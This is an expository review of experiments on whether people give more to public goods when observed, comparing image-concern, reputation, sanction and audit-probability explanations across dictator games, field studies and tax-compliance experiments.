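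Suppose everyone cares equally about their image and nobody is paid for giving. Extra visibility then raises everyone's gift by the same amount. Observers allow for this and still work out exactly how generous each person is, so nobody's image improves. But nobody can go back to giving less without looking less generous than they are.

Some people care more about their image than others, so it is harder to tell whether a large public gift comes from generosity or vanity. The more visible gifts are, the more they reflect differences in vanity, and the less credit observers give for them.

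A simple version of the model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that generosity and concern for image vary independently along bell curves, each with a variance of 1, and that giving becomes steadily more costly as the gift grows. Let r be the credit per dollar, meaning how much observers raise their estimate of a person's generosity when that person gives one more dollar. Each gift equals the person's generosity plus x × r × their concern for image, so the variance of gifts is 1 + x²r². Generosity accounts for 1 of this, which means that

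r = 1/(1 + x²r²).

When the visibility of gifts, x, rises from 2 to 10, r falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The image incentive to give, x × r, rises from 1 to 2, so making gifts five times as visible only doubles the incentive.

Paying people to give weakens the image motive, because observers can't tell whether the giver wanted the money. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson, who invited 238 people to become blood donors. Among women, 52% agreed without payment, 30% when offered about $7, and 53% when they could pass the money on to a charity. The figures for men were 28%, 37% and 33%. To explain the difference, Bénabou and Tirole have to assume that women care more about appearing compassionate. *Doing Good or Doing Well?* (Ariely, Bracha and Meier, 2009) also finds that payment is more likely to backfire when others can see the good deed, because it weakens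 the image motive.

The reward also depends on how many others give, because a free-rider looks unusually selfish when nearly everyone contributes, and a contributor looks unusually generous when hardly anyone does. Bénabou and Tirole find that when few people are ungenerous, avoiding shame is the stronger motive, and each person has more reason to give as others give more. When generous people are rare, the wish to stand out can dominate, and each person has less reason to give as others give more.

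### Hiding behind chance

In a dictator game, one player (the dictator) divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Typically, 20 to 30 percent of dictators give exactly half. *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm* (Andreoni and Bernheim, 2009) argues that a taste for fairness alone can't easily explain this. Near an even split, keeping a few extra cents makes the division barely less fair, so people who cared only about money and fairness should give a little less than half.

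In their model, dictators also want the audience to think them fair. Below half, giving more is a convincing sign of fairness because it reduces inequality, which fair-minded people dislike more than others do. Above half, giving more creates inequality, so fair-minded people are more reluctant to do it than others are. The fairest dictators therefore can't distinguish themselves by giving more than half, and they all give exactly half. Nobody gives slightly less, because looking less fair would matter more to them than the few cents saved.

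Andreoni and Bernheim then impose a fixed low transfer with probability p, and the recipient can't tell whether chance or the dictator was responsible. For example, suppose that the sum is $20, the imposed transfer is zero, and dictators can give only nothing or half. Their fairness t is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A dictator who keeps everything gets $10 more than one who gives half, but the unfairness bothers them as much as losing t × $10. Dictators value each 0.1 increase in the recipient's estimate of t at $1.20.

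If chance never intervenes, dictators whose concern for fairness, t, is below 0.4 keep everything. The audience believes that t averages 0.2 among people who give nothing and 0.7 among people who give half. Being rated at 0.7 instead of 0.2 is worth $6 to a dictator. For a dictator with t = 0.4, avoiding the unfairness of keeping everything is worth another $4, which makes them indifferent between giving half and giving nothing.

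If chance imposes a transfer of zero three quarters of the time, most recipients who get nothing have been unlucky, and their dictators are of average fairness, 0.5. If dictators behaved as before, the audience would rate a dictator whose recipient got nothing at about 0.46, and the gap between that rating and the rating for giving half would be worth only about $2.80. Dictators with t just above 0.4 would then prefer to keep the money. As they switch, those who still give half are fairer on average, so the gap widens again. Its value settles at $4, where dictators with t = 0.6 are indifferent between giving half and giving nothing. The table gives the result for each probability that Andreoni and Bernheim used in their experiment.

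| Chance of intervention (p) | Dictators who choose to give nothing | Dictators who choose to give half | Value of the image gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | $6.00 |
| 25% | 51% | 49% | $4.85 |
| 50% | 57% | 43% | $4.34 |
| 75% | 60% | 40% | $4.00 |

In the full model, dictators can also give amounts between the imposed amount and half. Those who do must give enough to set themselves apart from more selfish dictators. When the more selfish ones switch to the imposed amount, which observers may attribute to chance, those in the middle can give less too, and some who used to give half join the middle group. Andreoni and Bernheim prove that, as p rises, the group giving the imposed amount always grows and the group giving half shrinks.

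They tested this with 120 volunteers from economics courses at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Each pair divided $20, and each dictator made choices for p = 0, 25%, 50% and 75%. The low transfer was $0 in one version and $1 in the other. In pilot sessions, dictators had compensated recipients for possible bad luck, so chance imposed either the low transfer or the corresponding high transfer ($20 or $19) with equal probability. At the end, everyone in the room learned who the dictators were and how much each dictator's partner had received, but not whether chance had decided the amount.

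In the $0 version, 57% of dictators gave half and 30% gave nothing when chance played no part. As p increased, fewer gave half and more gave nothing. No one gave $1 at any value of p.

The $1 version, with 29 dictators, provides better evidence that they cared about their image:

| Dictator's choice | p = 0 | p = 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Give half | 69% | 34% |
| Give $1 | 3% | 48% |
| Give nothing | 17% | 10% |

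A dictator who wanted only money would have given nothing at every value of p. Chance never imposed a transfer of zero in this version, so a recipient who got nothing knew that the dictator had chosen it. Many dictators gave up a dollar to avoid this, while the 10% who still gave nothing apparently didn't care what the recipient knew. Across both versions, the shifts from p = 0 to 25% and from 25% to 50% were statistically significant, but the shift from 50% to 75% was not.

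The experiment doesn't establish that people value their image for its own sake. The dictators were students whose classmates could have treated them differently afterwards, and Andreoni and Bernheim don't try to separate concern for image from concern about that treatment. The audience always saw the amount, so the experiment varied how much the amount revealed about the dictator rather than the chance of being seen. A public-goods player whose group learns only the total is in a similar position, because someone else may be responsible for the missing money.

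### Paying to keep the recipient in the dark

An experiment in *What you don't know won't hurt me* (Dana, Cain and Dawes, 2006) is harder for a reputation theorist to explain. Forty dictators at Carnegie Mellon University decided how to divide $10 with an anonymous recipient, who didn't yet know about the game. The experimenters then offered each dictator $9 to leave, in which case the recipient would get nothing and never learn that there had been anything to share.

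Dictators who care only about how the money ends up should refuse the offer of $9 to leave, because a selfish dictator can keep all $10 and one who cares about the recipient can keep $9 and give away $1. Yet 11 of the 40 dictators (28%) took the $9. Two of them had planned to keep everything, so they paid a dollar purely to keep the recipient from knowing. The other nine had planned to give something. Whether dictators left had little to do with how much they had planned to give.

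Some dictators may have left to escape responsibility or to do what they thought the experimenters expected. Dana and colleagues therefore ran a second study with a "private" game, in which recipients were never told where any extra money came from, so leaving didn't change what the recipient knew. Only one dictator left.

The recipients in these studies were anonymous and had no way to reward or punish anyone. The experimenters knew what the dictators had done either way, so leaving couldn't have protected a dictator's standing with them. This is good evidence that dictators care what recipients believe, even when they gain nothing by it. Whether they care because of their image is less clear. Dana and colleagues put more weight on a wish not to fall short of what recipients expect, which is closer to guilt than to concern for image.

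The error-cost argument could still explain why people want to be thought well of. Dana and colleagues suggest that concern for appearances usually brings cooperation and helps people avoid punishment, and that people can't just turn it off when they are anonymous. People would then cooperate out of concern for their image, a concern that developed because a good reputation was beneficial in the past.

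### How the predictions differ from those of reputation

Concern for image differs most clearly from the pursuit of rewards when observers can't respond, because such observers should raise contributions only if people care about their image. Image should also still matter in a player's last round or just before they leave a community, when a good reputation has little time left to bring rewards.

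In the reputation models, observers judge an act by a fixed norm, such as whether a donor helped someone in good standing, whereas in the image models they consider the person's motive. The same contribution therefore earns less credit in the image models if the person was paid or made sure everyone saw. Bénabou and Tirole note that boasting about one's generosity often defeats its purpose and that people particularly admire anonymous donors, although typically fewer than 1% of donations are anonymous.

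Varying the chance of being seen is less useful for telling the theories apart. A player who can contribute any amount, and for whom each extra dollar is harder to give than the last, should contribute steadily more as that chance rises. But average contributions would also rise steadily if everyone followed the expected-value rule and V differed from person to person, because people would start contributing at different chances of being seen.

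### When anonymous contributions reveal more

If people behave well because others are watching, their behaviour shows little about how they will act unobserved. Hugh-Jones and Reinstein (2014), in *Exclude the bad actors or learn about the group*, apply this idea to a two-stage public-goods game. The first stage represents everyday life. The second represents a crisis, in which selfish people will free-ride because they have nothing left to lose. Some of the others will contribute only if they expect enough people to do the same, so it helps them to know how many members are selfish. But if the group can identify and exclude free-riders after the first stage, selfish members have a reason to hide by contributing.

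Hugh-Jones and Reinstein tested this with 150 participants, mostly students, at the University of Jena. In most sessions they played 15 rounds in groups of five that changed each round. Three "leaders" first contributed up to four tokens each to a small pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.5. The other two players then voted on whether to exclude a leader, and the computer carried out one of their votes. In the second stage, everyone except an excluded leader could contribute up to ten tokens to a pot that doubled. An excluded leader kept their ten tokens but got no share of the pot. In the "revealed" version, voters saw how much each leader had given, identified by a player number. In the anonymous version, they saw the three amounts without the numbers, so any leader they excluded was chosen at random.

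| | Anonymous first stage | Revealed first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Average first-stage contribution (of 4) | 2.14 | 2.42 |
| Average second-stage contribution (of 10) | 4.34 | 2.89 |
| Variation in leaders' second-stage contributions explained by their first | 31% | 3% |
| Average profit | €4.58 | €3.35 |

The revealed contributions were uninformative because even selfish leaders gained by giving. Leaders who gave nothing had a 72% chance of exclusion, compared with 13% for those who gave two tokens. An excluded free-rider lost about 4.6 tokens, their share of what the others contributed in the second stage. Giving two tokens therefore saved a selfish leader about 2.7 tokens on average and cost one, since half of each token came back. At these rates, no other contribution would have earned a selfish leader more.

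Players learned to distrust what they saw. In the later rounds, their predictions of others' second-stage contributions correlated with the actual amounts at 0.52 in the anonymous version and 0.10 in the revealed version. By the end, second-stage contributions had fallen below 15% of the maximum in the revealed version but stayed above 30% in the anonymous one.

The evidence is only suggestive. People in the same session influence each other, and when Hugh-Jones and Reinstein compare whole sessions to account for this, the difference in second-stage contributions is marginally significant (p = 0.08), and not significant if they leave out a short pilot session. The difference in profits is not significant by this test either. Their model also predicts a benefit only if good news about the group encourages people more than bad news discourages them, and if the first stage is big enough that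 selfish members won't contribute merely to raise everyone's hopes.

Leaders in this experiment contributed to avoid exclusion, which is a material motive, but a wish to look good would hide people's character in the same way. Hugh-Jones and Reinstein had already applied this idea to church donations in *The Benefit of Anonymity in Public Goods Games* (2010). Pledge cards make donations more visible and appear to raise more money, yet many congregations resist them. One possible reason is that members can trust one another more in hard times if they know that others give without being watched.

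### From dictator games to public goods

The experiments on hiding behind chance and on quiet exit both used dictator games, so their results may not apply to public goods. Some evidence suggests, though, that the effect isn't limited to dictator games. In *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, Li and Cox studied people who could repay or betray another player's trust. More of them betrayed it when the other player couldn't tell, although the payoffs were the same. Li and Cox explain this as a wish to spare others the pain of knowing, which is a different motive from protecting one's image.

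In a dictator game, the obvious fair standard is to give half, but in a public-goods game the standard depends on what the others give. Someone who gives $5 looks generous if the others give $2 and stingy if they give $10. This makes it harder to predict how people will be seen from the size of their contribution alone.

Free-riders in a public-goods game also have an excuse that dictators don't. They can say they expected everyone else to free-ride, whereas a dictator who gives nothing can't blame the recipient. The excuse is plausible, because players in the Jena experiment contributed less when they expected less from others. Even identified free-riders may therefore damage their image less than selfish dictators do, unless they chose after seeing that the others had contributed.

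## Do people contribute more when they are seen, and is reputation the reason?

Several of the five positions predict that people will contribute more when seen, so an increase alone can't show which is right. Experimenters can tell the positions apart by varying who is watching and what the watchers can do.

According to the error-cost argument, people may treat a harmless audience as if it could respond, so even a harmless audience should raise contributions somewhat. If people contribute because others might detect a plan to free-ride, revealing names after everybody has chosen should make no difference. The table gives the predictions of all five positions for three situations that experimenters can create.

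| Position | Names shown to people who cannot respond | Names also known in a later game in which players can help each other | No more helping, but names still shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | No rise | Rise | Falls back |
| Reputation | No rise | Rise, and contributors receive more help | Falls back |
| Error costs | Some rise | Rise | Falls part of the way |
| Visible intentions | No rise | No rise from this cause | No change |
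| Social image | Rise | Rise | Stays up |

Fear of sanctions, such as a fine or a snub after the experiment, belongs with the first two positions because V includes losses from sanctions.

### The average effect

People behave more generously when observed, but the average difference is small. Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson (2018), in *Does observability affect prosociality?*, combined 134 effects from 117 papers on topics such as economic games, donations, volunteering and voting. The average correlation between being observed and behaving generously was 0.14. If half of all participants in a study contributed, a correlation of that size would mean that about 57% of the observed participants contributed, compared with 43% of the others.

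Bradley and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.18, so the correlation in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.2 to almost 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.25 in public-goods games and other group dilemmas, compared with 0.12 in bargaining games such as the dictator game. It was also higher in the laboratory (0.17) than outside it (0.08).

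### Faces, amounts and the link between them

In Andreoni and Petrie's experiment, students had 20 tokens a round and a marginal return of 0.5. They played in five groups of five in turn, for eight rounds each. The table gives the results for their four conditions.

| What players saw besides the total | Average contribution | Gave nothing | Gave everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 40% | 7% |
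| Each amount, without photographs | 27% | 46% | 10% |
| Photographs, without individual amounts | 40% | 22% | 12% |
| Each amount under its owner's photograph | 48% | 22% | 20% |

In Andreoni and Petrie's experiment, contributions rose by more than half when students could see each other's photographs alongside the amount each had given. Showing only the amounts or only the photographs made no significant difference to average contributions. But students were about half as likely to give nothing when they could see each other's faces, even if nobody could tell who had given what. Andreoni and Petrie suggest that faces reduce the social distance between players, so part of the apparent effect of being seen may come from seeing the others.

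The size of the increase is uncertain. Only 20 students played the version with totals alone, and the statistical tests treat each student as independent, although members of a group influence one another.

Samak and Sheremeta (2013), in *Visibility of Contributors and Cost of Information*, separated the effect of being identified from the effect of seeing faces. In their experiment, 200 Purdue University students played in fixed groups of five for 20 rounds, with a marginal return of 0.4. In every condition, players saw their group's photographs and first names while deciding, and a ranked list of contributions afterwards. They contributed an average of 29% of their money when the list did not show who had given each amount, and 55% when it did. That was the only difference, so the increase must come from being identified.

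The expected-value rule doesn't easily explain this increase, because identifying a free-rider gives the others no new way to punish that person within the game.

A selfish player might still contribute early to set an example. Andreoni and Petrie found that some students regularly opened with at least 15 tokens and others with five or fewer. When names and amounts were both visible, the rest of the group gave 50% of their tokens on average if the generous openers outnumbered the stingy ones, and 34% if the stingy ones outnumbered the generous. A large gift sets much the same example in an anonymous list, but anonymous lists didn't raise contributions, so generous openers may set an example only if they get credit for it.

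### Pride and shame

Samak and Sheremeta also tested which players respond to being identified. In one condition they named only the two highest contributors in each round, and in another only the two lowest. In a third, players had to pay 15 cents to see who had given what, and the others never learned whether anyone had looked.

| Whose names appeared beside the amounts | Average contribution, all 20 rounds | Last five rounds |
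|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 29% | 15% |
| Everyone's | 55% | 34% |
| The top two | 35% | 17% |
| The bottom two | 56% | 29% |
| Everyone's, for a fee | 49% | 32% |

Naming the two lowest contributors raised contributions as much as naming everyone, while naming the top two had no significant effect. Samak and Sheremeta conclude that people care more about avoiding shame than winning prestige. Players named as top contributors gave less in the next round, perhaps because they didn't want to look like suckers.

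As they acknowledge, their comparison doesn't cleanly separate shame from prestige. When only the bottom two are named, the other three get some credit for not being on the list. To be named for prestige, a player also had to outdo three others, so someone who expected to fall short had no reason to try.

Absolute prestige did influence behaviour in another version of Andreoni and Petrie's game, which showed whether each photographed player had given "0–14 tokens" or "15–20 tokens" instead of the exact amount. The share of contributions at exactly 15 tokens rose from 12% to 32%. Total contributions hardly changed, because some people who would have given more stopped at 15. But about a fifth of contributions were the full 20 tokens, although the last five earned no extra credit.

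Andreoni and Petrie also gave players a choice between two pots with identical payoffs, one that showed who had given and one that didn't. Players put 53% of their tokens into the public pot and 3% into the anonymous one. Players typically commented afterwards that others would assume an anonymous giver had kept the tokens. Total contributions were higher than when naming was compulsory (56% against 48%), but the difference could be due to chance.

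Players paid the fee to look on fewer than 10% of the occasions when they could, and nearly half never looked. Contributions were still far above those in the anonymous condition. Contributors may have overestimated how often others would look, or even a small chance of being identified may have been enough to make them give more.

These results show that people adjust their contributions based on what others will be able to tell about them, but not why. Someone who wants admiration and someone who fears a cold reception in the next economics class would both give 15 tokens instead of 14 and try to stay out of the bottom two.

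### Names that stay in the laboratory

If players fear consequences after the experiment, being shown by photograph should affect them more than being shown by number, because a photograph lets others recognise them on campus. Guo (2023), in *Doing Good in the Digital World*, tested this with 308 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College. Groups of four stayed together for 32 rounds, with a marginal return of 0.5. Depending on the condition, players appeared to each other as a photograph, a random three-digit number or a cartoon avatar they had designed.

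Guo also varied whether players could match contributions to these identifiers. The "full" version showed each amount under the identifier of the player who gave it. The "partial" version sorted the amounts by size but left the identifiers in place, so a player had only a one-in-three chance of guessing which of the other three had given a particular amount. In a baseline with no identifiers and no individual amounts, players contributed 47% of their points.

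| Identifier | Partial: amounts listed separately | Full: each amount under its owner's identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 69% | 77% |
| Avatar | 54% | 79% |
| Photograph | 70% | 79% |

Guo reasoned that if players feared later punishment, they would contribute most with a photograph and full matching, the only condition in which others could both find out who had free-ridden and recognise them outside the laboratory. But a photograph raised contributions hardly more than a number did. This is the best evidence here against the idea that people contribute mainly because they fear what will happen afterwards. Each condition had only 10 to 14 groups, though, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

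The result also fits poorly with a simple theory of social image. Guo expected people to care more about what others thought of their face than of a number identifying them, but found no difference. People may care about the reputation of any label that stands for them, even a temporary one. Players of online games, for example, often seem to mind what strangers think of their characters.

Alternatively, players may have been responding to information about the others. They raised their next contribution by about 2 of their 20 points for each group member who had given more than they had. They cut it by 1.7 points in the partial version and 2.6 in the full version if someone else had given nothing. They may have been using the individual amounts to work out what the group considered a fair contribution.

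Guo infers that any identifier is enough to raise contributions if players also see individual amounts. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because it had no condition that listed amounts without identifiers. Guo relies on Andreoni and Petrie's finding that such a list has no effect, but their groups played together for eight rounds instead of 32.

### When a good name brings help

Experimenters can test reputation more directly by giving observers a way to reward contributors and then taking it away. Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) did this in *Reputation helps solve the ‘tragedy of the commons’*, with 114 first-year students in groups of six. The experiment is also a chapter of Semmann's (2003) doctoral thesis, *Human Cooperative Behavior*. The students played under invented names. In some rounds they could contribute to a public pot. In others, each player could pay to help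 another player after seeing what that person had done in both games, but couldn't directly return help they had received.

Ten groups alternated for 16 rounds between a public-goods game and a game in which players could help each other, and their contributions to the pot stayed high. Nine other groups played eight public-goods rounds in a row, and their contributions fell, as they usually do. Players were less likely to help someone who had just refused to contribute, as reputation theorists predict.

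All groups then played four more public-goods rounds. The experimenters told about half of the groups that there would be no more helping. Contributions fell sharply in those groups, while the groups that still thought help might follow kept contributing. Each player's choices still appeared under the same invented name, so anyone who contributed only to look good had as much reason to contribute as before.

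However, the announcement also told players that the game was about to end, which often lowers contributions. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2004) removed this problem in *Strategic investment in reputation* by giving each of 120 students two invented names and not saying how many rounds there would be. Players used one name in the helping game and in some public-goods rounds. They used the other only in public-goods rounds, and knew that their choices under it would never appear in the helping game.

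Each contribution cost €1.25 and returned about 42 cents to the contributor, so the net cost was 83 cents. A gift in the helping game was worth €2 to its recipient. Under the expected-value rule, contributing therefore paid if it raised the number of gifts the contributor could expect to receive later by more than about 0.42.

Groups that first used the name known in the helping game contributed in 63% of their choices, then in 44% after switching to the separate name. Groups that used the names in the opposite order increased their contributions from 48% to 66% of choices, even though contributions in a repeated public-goods game normally fall over time.

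These differences of 18 or 19 percentage points are the clearest evidence that people contribute to get help later. But choices made under the linked name reappeared on the screen in every helping round, so players may have contributed more partly to protect their image. The prospect of help also leaves many contributions unexplained, since players contributed almost half the time under the separate name.

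*Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* (2009), by the economists Dirk Engelmann and Urs Fischbacher, separated strategic from non-strategic helping by giving only half of the players a public score at any time. Players helped much more when their score was public, but even those with hidden scores tended to favour people who had helped others. This supports the reputation models' assumption that some people will reward a good reputation without expecting to gain from it. Strategic players earned more than the others. The game had no public pot, so applying these results to public goods is an inference.

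People reward contributors even when they didn't benefit from the contribution themselves. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, describes a version in which players in the helping game met some people who had contributed to the public pot of the players' own group and others who had contributed to a different group's. The players treated both alike, so they weren't simply repaying people for money they had gained.

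A good reputation doesn't always earn back what it costs, however. In an experiment in Semmann's thesis, students could donate to UNICEF between rounds of the helping game. Some groups included a student secretly working with the experimenters who always donated, and others included one who always refused. Players refused to help the refusers 52% of the time and the donors 30% of the time, but each mark given to UNICEF brought back only 33 pfennigs in help. The donors also received more votes when players chose someone to represent them on the students' council (eight against three in total), but nobody had told the players there would be a vote. A player who cared only about money should not have donated, yet Milinski reports that students gave UNICEF much less in control groups, where donations were private.

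### A sign-up sheet by the mailboxes

Laboratory players know that an experimenter is studying them. In *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) worked with a Californian electricity company to study people who didn't know they were in an experiment. The company wanted residents to let it turn down their air conditioners remotely when demand was high. This reduces the risk of blackouts for everyone but causes some discomfort for those who join.

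Residents of 15 homeowners' associations received a letter inviting them to sign up on a sheet, usually next to the shared mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and apartment number and others only for a code. Among 1,408 residents, 8.8% signed up when they had to give their names and 3.0% when they gave a code.

The company had previously offered people $25 to join, and Yoeli and colleagues estimate that this payment raised sign-ups by only 0.9 percentage points. They calculate that the company would have had to pay $174 to match the effect of names, assuming that the effect of a payment is proportional to its size.

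Their article puts the effect of names at "over four times" that of the payment in the abstract and "over seven times" in the results section. It doesn't explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that the figures cover different people. The results section compares the 1,408 residents above, while the abstract refers to 2,413. The other 1,005 received a letter that didn't present the scheme as a public good, and names raised their sign-ups by only 2.5 points. The average of the two increases, weighted by group size, is 4.4 points, which is about five times the effect of the payment.

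Yoeli and colleagues argue that reputation was responsible, because names worked best where neighbours would have most to do with each other.

| Residents | Signed up with a code | Signed up with a name |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| Apartments | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Row houses and individual homes | 2.4% | 3.8% |

Owners expect to live near the same people for longer than renters, so they have more to lose from a bad reputation. Neighbours meet more often in apartment buildings. These patterns persisted when Yoeli and colleagues controlled for differences such as past electricity use and missed payments.

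But the sheets in apartment buildings were also more conspicuous, which would strengthen people's concern for their image. Owners may want their long-term neighbours to like them even if they never need a favour. The experiment recorded who signed up but not how neighbours treated them afterwards, so it contains no direct evidence that signing up was rewarded.

The comparison between letters supports the reputation theory less than it first appears to. Yoeli and colleagues predicted that names would matter less when the letter didn't describe a public good, because neighbours wouldn't think badly of people who stayed out. The effect of names was smaller with that letter, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.098). But sign-ups by name were almost the same as with the public-good letter (8.6% against 8.8%). The effect shrank because twice as many people signed up anonymously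 (6.1% against 3.0%), which the reputation theory doesn't explain.

Shame is also an unlikely motive, because the sheet listed the people who joined. A neighbour could identify a free-rider only by noticing a missing name, and more than 90% of names were missing. Those who signed probably hoped for credit, which fits Bénabou and Tirole's prediction that standing out is the stronger motive when few people are generous. In Samak and Sheremeta's groups, by contrast, most people gave something and the two lowest contributors were easy to see.

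### Telling the motives apart

Reputation and fear of sanctions are hard to separate because much of the punishment in these experiments consists of refusing help. To the free-rider, losing a €2 gift is the same as paying a €2 fine. But refusing help saves the other player money, while fining someone usually costs money. Milinski describes an experiment that allowed both, in which players fined each other much less often than when fines were the only sanction, and mainly fined free-riders.

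Neither motive works unless people respond to how much others contribute. Yoeli and colleagues cite an experiment that linked a public-goods game to a series of two-person games, in which players could retaliate against individual free-riders. This produced high contributions in the United States, but not among students in Romania, because they didn't sanction free-riders. If wanting to look good were enough, contributions should have risen in Romania too, unless people there saw nothing shameful in free-riding.

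In the studies that Bradley and colleagues combined, being observed had about twice the effect when participants expected their choices to influence how others treated them during the experiment (a correlation of 0.25 against 0.12). The effect was also larger in repeated games than in single ones (0.27 against 0.11). Reputation theorists would expect both differences. But some effect remained when choices had no such consequences, which suggests that people also care about their image or act out of caution.

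The largest effect came from passive observers, who watched but did not play. In those 12 studies the correlation averaged 0.35, compared with 0.15 when the observers were fellow participants. Reputation theory predicts the opposite, because only participants could respond during the experiment. Bradley and colleagues suggest that the passive observers watched more closely, and in one public-goods experiment these observers stood directly behind the players. The researchers also mention that players may have wondered what would happen if they met the observer outside the experiment, in which case reputation would still matter.

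Such comparisons between studies are only suggestive, since the experiments differed in many ways. When Bradley and colleagues analysed the main factors together, only repeated play still had a significant effect. They also had to leave out many studies of helping games because those studies had no unobserved group for comparison.

A small change to the experiment with two names would separate the motives better. The experimenters could still display each player's record in the helping rounds but have a computer decide at random who received help. Players would still have an image to protect, but contributing would no longer affect whether they received help. A concern for image would explain the 18-point difference if players contributed as much as before under the linked name, while the prospect of help would explain it if contributions fell to the level of the separate name.

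## Do contributions follow the size of the chance of being seen?

Most experiments so far compare people who know that others will see their choice with people who know that nobody will. That comparison shows whether observation matters, but not whether a 50% chance of it matters more than a 5% chance. Few experimenters have studied the chances in between, and most of them used tax audits or uncertain punishment.

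### The predicted curve

Under the expected-value rule, a single player switches from giving nothing to giving everything at the threshold chance q*, but a population responds more gradually because some people have more to lose than others. If contributing costs each of 100 people a net $6, and their foregone benefits V range evenly from $0 to $60, a 20% chance of being seen makes contributing worthwhile for the 50 people with V above $30. A 50% chance makes it worthwhile for the 80 people with V above $12. Nobody contributes at a chance of 10% or less, and the 10 people with V below $6 never contribute.

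The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people often act as if small chances were larger than they are. Suppose the same 100 people treat a 5% chance as 11%, 10% as 17%, 20% as 26% and 80% as 67%. Or suppose they react to any mention of observers as if they were certain to be seen. The table gives the share who would contribute in each case.

| Chance of being seen | Expected value | Overweighting small chances | Reacting to the mention |
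|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 0% | 9% | 90% |
| 10% | 0% | 41% | 90% |
| 20% | 50% | 62% | 90% |
| 80% | 88% | 85% | 90% |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The three columns are almost the same between 80% and 100%, so an experiment needs small chances of being observed to tell them apart.

A direct test would be a public-goods game in which experimenters tell players the chance that others will learn who gave what, and vary that chance across several levels. A search up to 2026 found no such experiment, but it was too brief to rule one out. Andreoni and Bernheim's dictator game varied a probability, but not the chance of being seen. In Kamei's *Voluntary Disclosure of Information and Cooperation in Simultaneous-Move Economic Interactions*, players in a two-person public-goods game chose whether to reveal their past behaviour. Disclosure strengthened cooperation under some conditions,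 but a fair number of players hid their record and then behaved opportunistically.

When Samak and Sheremeta charged players a fee to look at names, players looked so rarely that the chance of at least one of the four others looking was no more than about a third. Contributions still kept about three quarters of the gain from naming everyone. Players need not have misjudged the chance to respond this way, because in the expected-value column a one-in-three chance would persuade a similar proportion, 70 of the 90 people who would contribute if certain to be seen.

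### A telephone call that may never come

Voting resembles contributing to a public good, because it takes each voter some time and one vote hardly ever changes the result. *Potential follow-up increases private contributions to public goods* (Rogers, Ternovski and Yoeli, 2016) reports an experiment on 770,946 registered voters before the 2010 US general election. It was run with America Votes, a political organisation that most of the voters had probably never heard of. About 347,000 people received a letter that used several techniques known to raise turnout. Another 347,000 received the same letter with an added line saying that they "may be called after the election" to discuss their experience at the polls, and a closing paragraph that repeated this. The other 77,000 received nothing.

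Turnout was 40.88% with no letter, 41.36% with the plain letter and 41.60% with the added warning. The warning therefore added 0.24 points, or about one voter for every 420 letters. That is small, but larger than the 0.19 points that a typical letter of this kind adds in total, according to a review of 79 experiments. The estimate is imprecise (p = 0.033), and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly half a point. Both letters said the sender hoped public records would show that the recipient had voted, so even readers of the plain letter knew that somebody could check.

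Rogers and colleagues doubt that people were deliberately calculating, because the call was uncertain and would only be a conversation with a stranger. They think it more likely that the warning made people feel accountable, or reminded them of future conversations in which voting might come up. But they can't rule out deliberate calculation, and some recipients may have wanted to avoid disappointing the caller or having to lie.

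By the strict definition, the warning barely changed q, because the caller had no obvious way to reward or punish anyone. A voter who followed the expected-value rule would have ignored it, as nearly all the recipients apparently did. Every warning used the same vague "may", so the experiment can't show whether a larger chance would have had a larger effect. Rogers and colleagues expect such warnings to become less effective if the calls never come.

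### Paying tax under a known chance of audit

Tax researchers can state the chance of being seen as a number. Taxes pay for public goods, an audit reveals who has underpaid, and the fine takes the place of V. The observer in these studies is an official who imposes a fixed penalty, so the studies are better evidence on how people treat probabilities than on how they feel about an audience.

Alm, McClelland and Schulze (1992), in *Why Do People Pay Taxes*, built a public-goods game into a tax experiment. Players received an income in each round, decided how much of it to report, and paid 40% of the reported amount in tax. The experimenters multiplied the total tax and divided it equally among the group. Players caught underreporting in an audit paid 15 times the missing tax. Alm (1996), in *Explaining Tax Compliance*, gives the results for three chances of audit.

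| Chance of audit | Expected fine per dollar of unpaid tax | Average compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.00 | 20.0% |
| 2% | $0.30 | 50.3% |
| 10% | $1.50 | 67.5% |

Leaving aside what players get back from the pot, evasion breaks even when the chance of audit is one in 15, or about 7%. Players who cared only about their average earnings would have paid nothing at 2% and everything at 10%. Compliance instead rose gradually, even though these players all faced the same fine. In the invented population, the curve is smooth because V differs from person to person. Each of the first two percentage points in the chance of audit added about 15 points to compliance, and each of the next eight added about two.

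Alm and colleagues conclude that some people, though not all, give too much weight to a small chance of audit. They also found that people paid partly because they valued the public good. With a 2% chance of audit, compliance was 43.5% when the taxes funded nothing, 53.7% when the experimenters doubled the taxes paid, and 59.2% when they multiplied them by six. But even 43.5% is more than twice the compliance when no audit was possible.

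Risk aversion could also explain why people paid at 2%, since a player who reported nothing stood to lose six times the round's income. But by Becker's result, risk-averse people should respond more to the fine than to the chance of conviction, and Alm found the reverse. In experiments with smaller fines, he estimates that a 10% rise in the audit rate increases reported income by 1.7%, while a 10% rise in the fine increases it by only 0.4%. Because the conditions differed from those of the 1992 experiment, these estimates weaken the explanation without ruling it out.

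Both responses are weak. In another of Alm's experiments, which had no public good, audited evaders paid twice the tax they had evaded, so evasion was profitable on average at any audit rate below 50%. Raising the audit rate from 5% to 30% increased the share of tax paid only from 27.7% to 34.3%.

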